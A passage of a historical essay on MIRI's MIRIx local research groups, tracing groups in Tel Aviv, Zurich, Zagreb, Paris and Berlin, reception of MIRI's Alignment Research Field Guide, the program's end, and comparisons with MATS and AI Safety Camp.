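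The group may still have helped MIRI notice Eisenstat. He had copied his workshop report to James Cook, whom MIRI had hired by the following month to help look after the program. In 2018 MIRI said that it generally hired people it had come to know, and advised anyone who wanted to join its theoretical research to get to know it through LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or a local MIRIx group. Eisenstat had followed roughly this path. But the group gave him at most an early reason to write to MIRI, since he could have met MIRI in some other way and, as a student doing research in logic, did not need the group to teach him the subject.

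### Tel Aviv and Zurich

A group in Tel Aviv planned a workshop at a makers' space for 18 July 2014. According to the notice, *MIRIx Tel-Aviv*, the subject was to be probabilities for logical sentences, for use in updateless decision theory.

An agent that follows this theory chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. To compare policies, it considers what would happen if its own program returned each one. But the program will return only one. For every other policy, the statement "my program returns this policy" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including both that the policy would earn a fortune and that it would earn nothing. An agent that is still uncertain what its program returns can instead give each possibility a probability and estimate how well it would do in each case. This requires sensible probabilities for logical statements,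 which the workshop was meant to study.

The notice lists no names, so it doesn't show whether Kosoy proposed the subject or even attended. It does show that the group was studying something close to her interests, since she went to MIRI's logical uncertainty workshop ten months later. Her profile on the site of MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, is titled *Vanessa Kosoy* and describes her as research lead at the organization CORAL and director of AI research at another, ALTER. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, Israel, and does the same research in all three positions. She can therefore work on her own questions and also have a supervisor, a combination that a local group could not offer. No known paper or post links any of her results to a MIRIx meeting.

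According to the notice, *MIRIx workshop on Logical Induction*, Zurich's first workshop was to start at 8:30 a.m. on 1 April 2017 at the University of Zurich. The organizer would introduce the main ideas of the logical induction paper without technical detail. The group would then study the mathematics it needed, and might start some original research if things went quickly.

This is close to the "study, then contribute" model that MIRI rejects in the guide. It was a reasonable plan for this paper, because someone who doesn't know what a trader is can't do much with a theorem about traders. But it left original research until last, after a day of difficult mathematics, when the group was most likely to run out of time. Following Kosoy's rule of thinking before reading, the organizer could have described the Benford test, let people spend an hour trying to invent an algorithm that passes it,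 and then opened the paper. They would almost certainly have failed, as the Los Angeles group did for six months, but they would have understood what the paper's definitions were for.

The notice doesn't show how many people came, or whether the workshop took place at all.

### Zagreb and Kagoshima

Both of the Zagreb group's contacts worked on a paper that appeared in February 2020, eleven months after the guide. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) measured how much academic work existed on different parts of the field. They ran 13 queries in three publication databases, refining each until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Research had grown strongly since 2015, and work on making AI systems interpretable contributed most to that growth. They found almost no work on AI policy from before 2018, and they considered value alignment the most important subject in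 the long run.

The counts are rough. For instance, the query for interpretability would catch any paper that used the word "interpretable" and the phrase "artificial intelligence". The databases also miss much of the work that interested MIRIx groups. Juric and colleagues note that much interesting research appears only on preprint sites or in blogs and their comments, which makes people more likely to reinvent what others have done. A group that kept its results private would add to this problem.

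The paper does not credit a MIRIx group, and it is a very different kind of project from the one MIRI recommends. In the guide, MIRI contrasts its own way of working with trying to "figure out top-down what the field as a whole needs", which is roughly what a survey does. But for a student working with a lecturer, a survey has practical advantages that MIRI's method lacks. Its method is clear, the authors can tell when they have finished, and it fits a format that journals and conferences already accept.

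Jurić was a student and Brčić a member of staff at the University of Zagreb, so they could have written the paper without a local group. Brčić's *Curriculum Vitae* gives project scheduling as the subject of his 2015 doctoral thesis. In 2023 he and Roman Yampolskiy published a survey of results about what AI systems cannot do, and he now leads a project on the alignment and interpretability of language models, due to run until 2029. He evidently moved into AI safety and stayed. MIRIx may have helped him do that, or he may have become a contact because he was already interested. His CV doesn't mention the group, but academics rarely list reading groups.

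A web search for the Kagoshima group, in southern Japan, found no paper or post that credits it. This is weak evidence, for the same reasons as with the Seattle and Vancouver groups.

### Paris and Berlin

MIRI noted that the guide might be useful to people outside MIRIx. The organizer of the Paris meetup agreed in a comment on MIRI's post. In January 2019, this organizer gave up on a paper and asked about the last alignment researcher on Earth instead.

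The session had failed even though the organizer had prepared material at several levels of difficulty, including a podcast, a blog post, the original paper and a more recent one. Guests could discuss the subject at whatever level they liked without noticing that they didn't know the basics. The organizer thought that asking questions out of real curiosity had revived the evening.

The session took place two months before MIRI published the guide, so it isn't evidence that following the guide helps. It also isn't entirely independent support for MIRI's approach, because the organizer asked the Paris guests one of MIRI's own questions. The organizer had first heard it a year earlier, in an interview for MIRI's summer program, and had seen Demski play the receiver at a summer school.

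The comment also shows why such stories are hard to use as evidence. The organizer invited other readers to describe whichever experience of running a group "resonates the most" with the guide. People who answer will naturally choose evenings when the approach worked and leave out those when, for example, an open question got an hour of silence.

The same commenter made a better suggestion, that organizers return to the guide before and after every meetup. An organizer who did this for a year and kept notes on both good and bad meetups could tell MIRI a lot about how well its advice works. No commenter reports having tried this.

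The clearest sign that the guide reached new organizers after 2019 is a post from Berlin, which was not on MIRI's final list of groups. *AI Safety Berlin Kickoff Meetup*, dated 18 April 2022, links to the guide, according to the list of links that GreaterWrong shows below it. The link suggests that someone involved thought the guide worth sharing, but it doesn't show that the people at the meetup read it, or that they elected a president and split into pairs.

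### How readers received the guide

The LessWrong comments on the guide are mostly warm. The person who curated the post (chose it as recommended reading for the whole site) valued it both for alignment and as a general guide to setting up local research groups. Another reader wanted it in a printed book, then thought a pamphlet might be better. One reader stopped after the first section, "for the reasons specified in it", and still called it an awesome introduction. MIRI might have counted this as a success, although the reader missed all the advice on running a group.

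The main criticism was of the guide's framing. One reviewer called it a truly excellent guide to discovering ideas with others, but complained that MIRI had made it seem relevant only to alignment when it could obviously have been useful to anyone building a serious intellectual community. Another commenter liked the introduction but thought it didn't fit the rest, which seemed useful for starting any kind of research group.

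They are right about the advice on food, conversation and membership. A group studying medieval law could use almost all of it, but would have no reason to open a document called *Alignment Research Field Guide*. The advice on choosing questions is less general. A group whose subject has good textbooks and settled methods has more to gain from reading, and less reason to limit reading to under half of its meetings. MIRI also had a practical reason to frame the guide around alignment, since it was paying for groups to work on that subject.

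LessWrong's users review and vote on older posts each year. The site's post on the voting results for 2019, dated 1 February 2021, links to the guide, so the guide was probably among the posts they considered. MIRI also linked to the guide in its December 2019 appeal for donations.

GreaterWrong lists 26 posts and comments that link to the guide, counting cross-posts once. They date from March 2019 to June 2023, with 16 from 2022 or 2023, so people were still recommending or discussing the guide long after MIRI announced it. Only the Berlin post's title announces a local group. Other titles concern getting started in AI safety independently, writing research proposals, mental health, and type theory. Judging by these titles, many of the guide's later readers were working alone.

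## Why MIRIx ended and what took its place

MIRI gave no reason for ending MIRIx. It added a notice to the top of the program's page announcing that the program was discontinued "as of 2024" and thanking past organizers and participants, but left the old invitation to apply underneath. The likely causes can therefore only be inferred from what else was happening at MIRI.

### MIRI loses hope in its research

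In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A MIRI staff member explained in 2022 that the leaders thought MIRI's research was producing results too slowly to matter before somebody built AI smarter than people, not that all of it was worthless. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

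A program for beginners looks less useful on that schedule. The Los Angeles group is MIRIx's strongest example, and its work led to a theory that nobody can run. Garrabrant's decisive idea came 22 months after the group's first workshop, even though both founders had been working on the problem before they met.

This pessimism doesn't fully explain the closure, because the same staff member also wrote that a good way to find a direction the leaders would be excited by was to have hundreds of people try hundreds of different approaches, since nobody could tell in advance which would work. This is close to the guide's argument about the iron cube, and is a reason to keep MIRIx open.

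The program wasn't expensive either. If all 15 groups on the final list had met every other week and spent $72 on food each time, they would have cost MIRI about $28,000 a year. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so that would have been about half a percent of its budget at most. The staff time needed to answer organizers and visit new groups probably cost more.

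### The turn to policy, and the theorists' departure

In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority, though it would still support some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Mathematical research groups like MIRIx could do little to bring about such an agreement.

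This was also MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022. MIRI had used its newsletters to recruit for MIRIx in 2014 and to publicize the guide in 2019, so for almost two years it lacked one of its main ways of telling people about the groups.

As part of the change of strategy, MIRI soon eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which worked on embedded agency and related theory (Demski, 2024). Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial sponsorship, but decided to part ways.

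Some readers objected that a halt in AI development is useful only if somebody spends the extra time on research, and that MIRI therefore had good reason to keep sponsoring the team. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in this particular research to support it themselves, but thought it better for the research to exist than not.

MIRI did not say which month it ended MIRIx, so the program may have closed before or after the team left. Either way, the departure removed most of MIRIx's purpose, because it left MIRI with few theorists to run research workshops or give new groups their tutorial, and hardly any theory jobs to offer.

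### Had the groups already stopped?

Few MIRIx groups may still have been active when the program ended. No known record of a MIRIx group is dated after March 2019. The pandemic would have interrupted any groups still meeting in person a year later, but no known document shows that it ended one.

MIRI's advice to job seekers is better evidence. In 2018, MIRI still recommended local MIRIx groups to would-be theorists. When the staff member answered a similar question in 2022, he or she didn't mention MIRIx and instead suggested posting new ideas on LessWrong or, for people who didn't fit MIRI's narrow needs, considering Redwood Research, another alignment organization. The most likely explanation is that MIRI had stopped relying on the groups years before it formally ended the program during a broader reorganization.

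### Introducing people to the problem

MIRIx was partly meant to get more people thinking about AI safety, and student groups now do much of this. AISST, a student group at Harvard, runs weekend workshops every semester with its counterpart at MIT. In the fall of 2024 they planned two, with talks, small group discussions and short research sessions.

Apart from the talks, this is much like the workshop Patrick LaVictoire recommended to MIRIx organizers in 2014. But most of the students already belong to one of the two groups or have recently finished an introductory course the groups teach, so they don't have to spend Saturday learning the basic terms. Researchers from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic have also come to talk with them. A MIRIx group had to find its own teachers and critics, as the Waterloo group did when Sam Eisenstat offered to lecture on logic.

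The workshops are of little use to people who have left university or live far from one with such a group. MIRI now reaches many more of these people through interviews and a popular book than MIRIx ever did, but it asks them to support a halt to AI development rather than to attempt proofs.

### Finding researchers

MATS, which lists Vanessa Kosoy as a mentor, now does far more to find and train new researchers than MIRIx did. It pairs fellows with established researchers for about ten weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley. Its summer cohorts have grown quickly, according to its *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages.

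| Summer cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

By comparison, about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by March 2015. MIRI and other organizations supplied mentors to MATS in 2022, so MIRI was already meeting newcomers there while MIRIx still officially existed.

By MATS's own count, 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and the program has produced more than 215 publications in four years. In spring 2026 MATS reported 527 alumni, 10% of whom had co-founded active AI safety startups. These figures don't show how much difference the program made, because MATS chooses people who are likely to enter the field anyway, and nobody has compared them with similar applicants it narrowly rejected.

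*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis, describes a survey that 123 MATS fellows answered in 2025. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who had done well were probably more likely to reply. Still, three of these four benefits come from working with someone whose opinion employers trust, an opportunity most MIRIx groups could not offer.

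AI Safety Camp is closer to MIRIx in cost and in how much it leaves to participants. Its teams work online for three months on projects the organizers have approved in advance. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants and only two staff. For the 2026 edition, the camp estimated that it could run 25 projects for $40,000, or $1,600 each. A MIRIx group that met every other week and spent $72 on food at each meeting would have cost about $1,870 a year.

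AI Safety Camp can be this cheap because volunteers lead the teams. It invites people with some research experience to propose a project, helps them turn it into a plan, and lets them choose their team from the applicants. MIRIx founders could also choose their projects and teams, but they had to find members among people they knew or could reach in their own city.

After the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp reported that some projects had led to published papers, funded follow-up research or full-time work in the field. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, credits the camp's alumni with 43 jobs and 10 new organizations. Counting jobs may be misleading because a few people often do most of the research that turns out to matter, and the same count for MIRIx would have included Garrabrant as just one job.

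### Demski as a supervisor

Abram Demski, who posted the Field Guide for research groups without a supervisor, is almost certainly one of the mentors in MATS's autumn 2026 cohort. MATS gives the mentor's name only as Abram, but his stream on agent foundations is about when one limited reasoner should come to trust another, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists two recent pieces by Demski on trust.

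The table compares his stream with a MIRIx group and with AI Safety Camp.

| | MIRIx group | Demski's MATS stream | AI Safety Camp, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | None, or a MIRI researcher at the first meeting | An hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting every week | A project lead, with weekly team meetings |
| Pay | Expenses | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Probably none, since stipends needed a much larger budget |
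| Length | As long as people keep coming | Ten weeks, full time | Three months, ten hours a week |
| Selection | Founders choose, often after a meeting or two | MATS reviews applications, then the mentor chooses | The project lead chooses |
| Question | Members choose, and can change it at any meeting | Mentor and fellow agree on one by the second week | The lead proposes one before the team exists |

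The largest difference is time. A fellow working 40 hours a week gets 400 hours in ten weeks, while a MIRIx group might have spent about 100 hours together in a year. The fellow spends about 30 of those hours with Demski, including ten one-on-one. MATS provides another $8,000 a month for computing, though someone proving theorems may not need much of it.

But ten weeks is short for theoretical work. The Los Angeles group needed about six months to find even an ugly algorithm that passed the Benford test. MATS expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program ends. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says it has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants. A MIRIx group could work on a problem for years without asking for permission, as long as its members didn't move away or lose interest.

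### Choosing people

Getting into MATS is much harder than joining a MIRIx group. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS application data, about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort received offers, or about one in 18. Applicants supplied their background and were scored automatically before the mentors ranked them.

Even so, the selection process only partly predicted how mentors later rated their fellows. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A standard coding test helped predict who would get in, but not who would do well. The ratings cover only people who had already passed the selection, and it is harder to distinguish between people who are all fairly good from their applications. The results therefore don't mean that MATS would do equally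 well by choosing at random.

It does suggest that MIRI's informal approach was more sensible than it may look. Founders who invite someone to an afternoon of research see how that person listens, argues and handles being wrong, which they couldn't learn from an application form. The guide's advice to separate visitors from members lets founders see this in someone before making them a member. But founders choose from whoever is nearby, and may still pick the people they find most agreeable.

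For MATS, Demski says he wants roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone strong in one and weak in the other might manage, but would struggle either to produce proofs or to see which theorems are worth proving. A MIRIx group could divide these skills between two members, as long as each could understand the other.

### Do mentors make everyone ask the same questions?

MATS is open to an objection in the guide, that newcomers will all inherit the same questions and assumptions, because it organizes streams around its mentors' research agendas. Applicants choose a stream much as they would choose a doctoral supervisor. A fellow who thinks their mentor's whole agenda is mistaken will find it awkward to argue this during the ten-week program, especially if they need a reference afterwards.

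Mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows. Demski discusses his current research with fellows and asks what interests them before they settle on a topic. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically, each fellow and mentor choose a project that fits the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Another mentor, who works on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, looks for applicants who already have their own ideas.

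MIRIx's record also weakens the objection. The Los Angeles, Waterloo, Tel Aviv and Zurich groups all took up logical uncertainty, and the Seattle group read about a closely related subject. They had no supervisor, but they read papers by MIRI's researchers and their collaborators, so they mostly took their questions from MIRI. A hundred mentors with different agendas probably give newcomers more starting points than 15 groups with the same reading list.

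They also make it less likely that a few researchers will become the bottleneck MIRI worried about. For the summer of 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, several times the number of researchers MIRI ever had available to send to new groups.

A subtler version of the worry remains. Mentors tend to work where the money and jobs are, so if newcomers follow their mentors, a field can have a hundred agendas and still neglect the kind of work MIRIx was for. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on improving the behavior of existing models through training, compared with one to ten on "tiling agents", the problem of how an agent can change itself without losing its goals. These estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. MATS's theory track, one of its seven tracks, offers some protection against this neglect.

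Mentored programs also leave many people out. More than 2,000 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 did not get a place, though MATS encourages people to apply again. Others cannot leave a job or family for ten weeks. These people could still meet in small groups on Saturdays, and they are closer to the guide's intended readers than most of those who got in.

### Theory after MIRI

Several people from the MIRIx years still work on similar problems. Arb Research's list of work from 2025 includes a theory of concepts by Eisenstat, a paper by Garrabrant and others on how different levels of description fit together, and one by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on where a standard model of intelligence fails for embedded agents. Hutter also co-wrote both Canberra papers. Kosoy's research program has about three full-time workers and receives money from private funders and two British government bodies.

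The former MIRI researchers have found it harder to replace their old team. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for funding on behalf of several of them, but AFFINE received relatively little. Most of the researchers were still looking for money individually. The researcher Alex Altair has run a fellowship called Dovetail, which gives newcomers another way into agent foundations.

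It is unclear whether any self-organized theory groups like MIRIx are meeting in 2026. The closest known case is Groundless, which does conceptual work on alignment and ran three tracks in that year's AI Safety Camp. One explored the claim that AI systems will continue to struggle to have integrity even as they become more intelligent. Groundless used the camp to find people to work on its own questions, and finding people had been a problem for many MIRIx founders. Groundless has no known connection to the guide. The latest known post or comment linking to the guide dates from June 2023, but a group could use it privately without leaving a link online.
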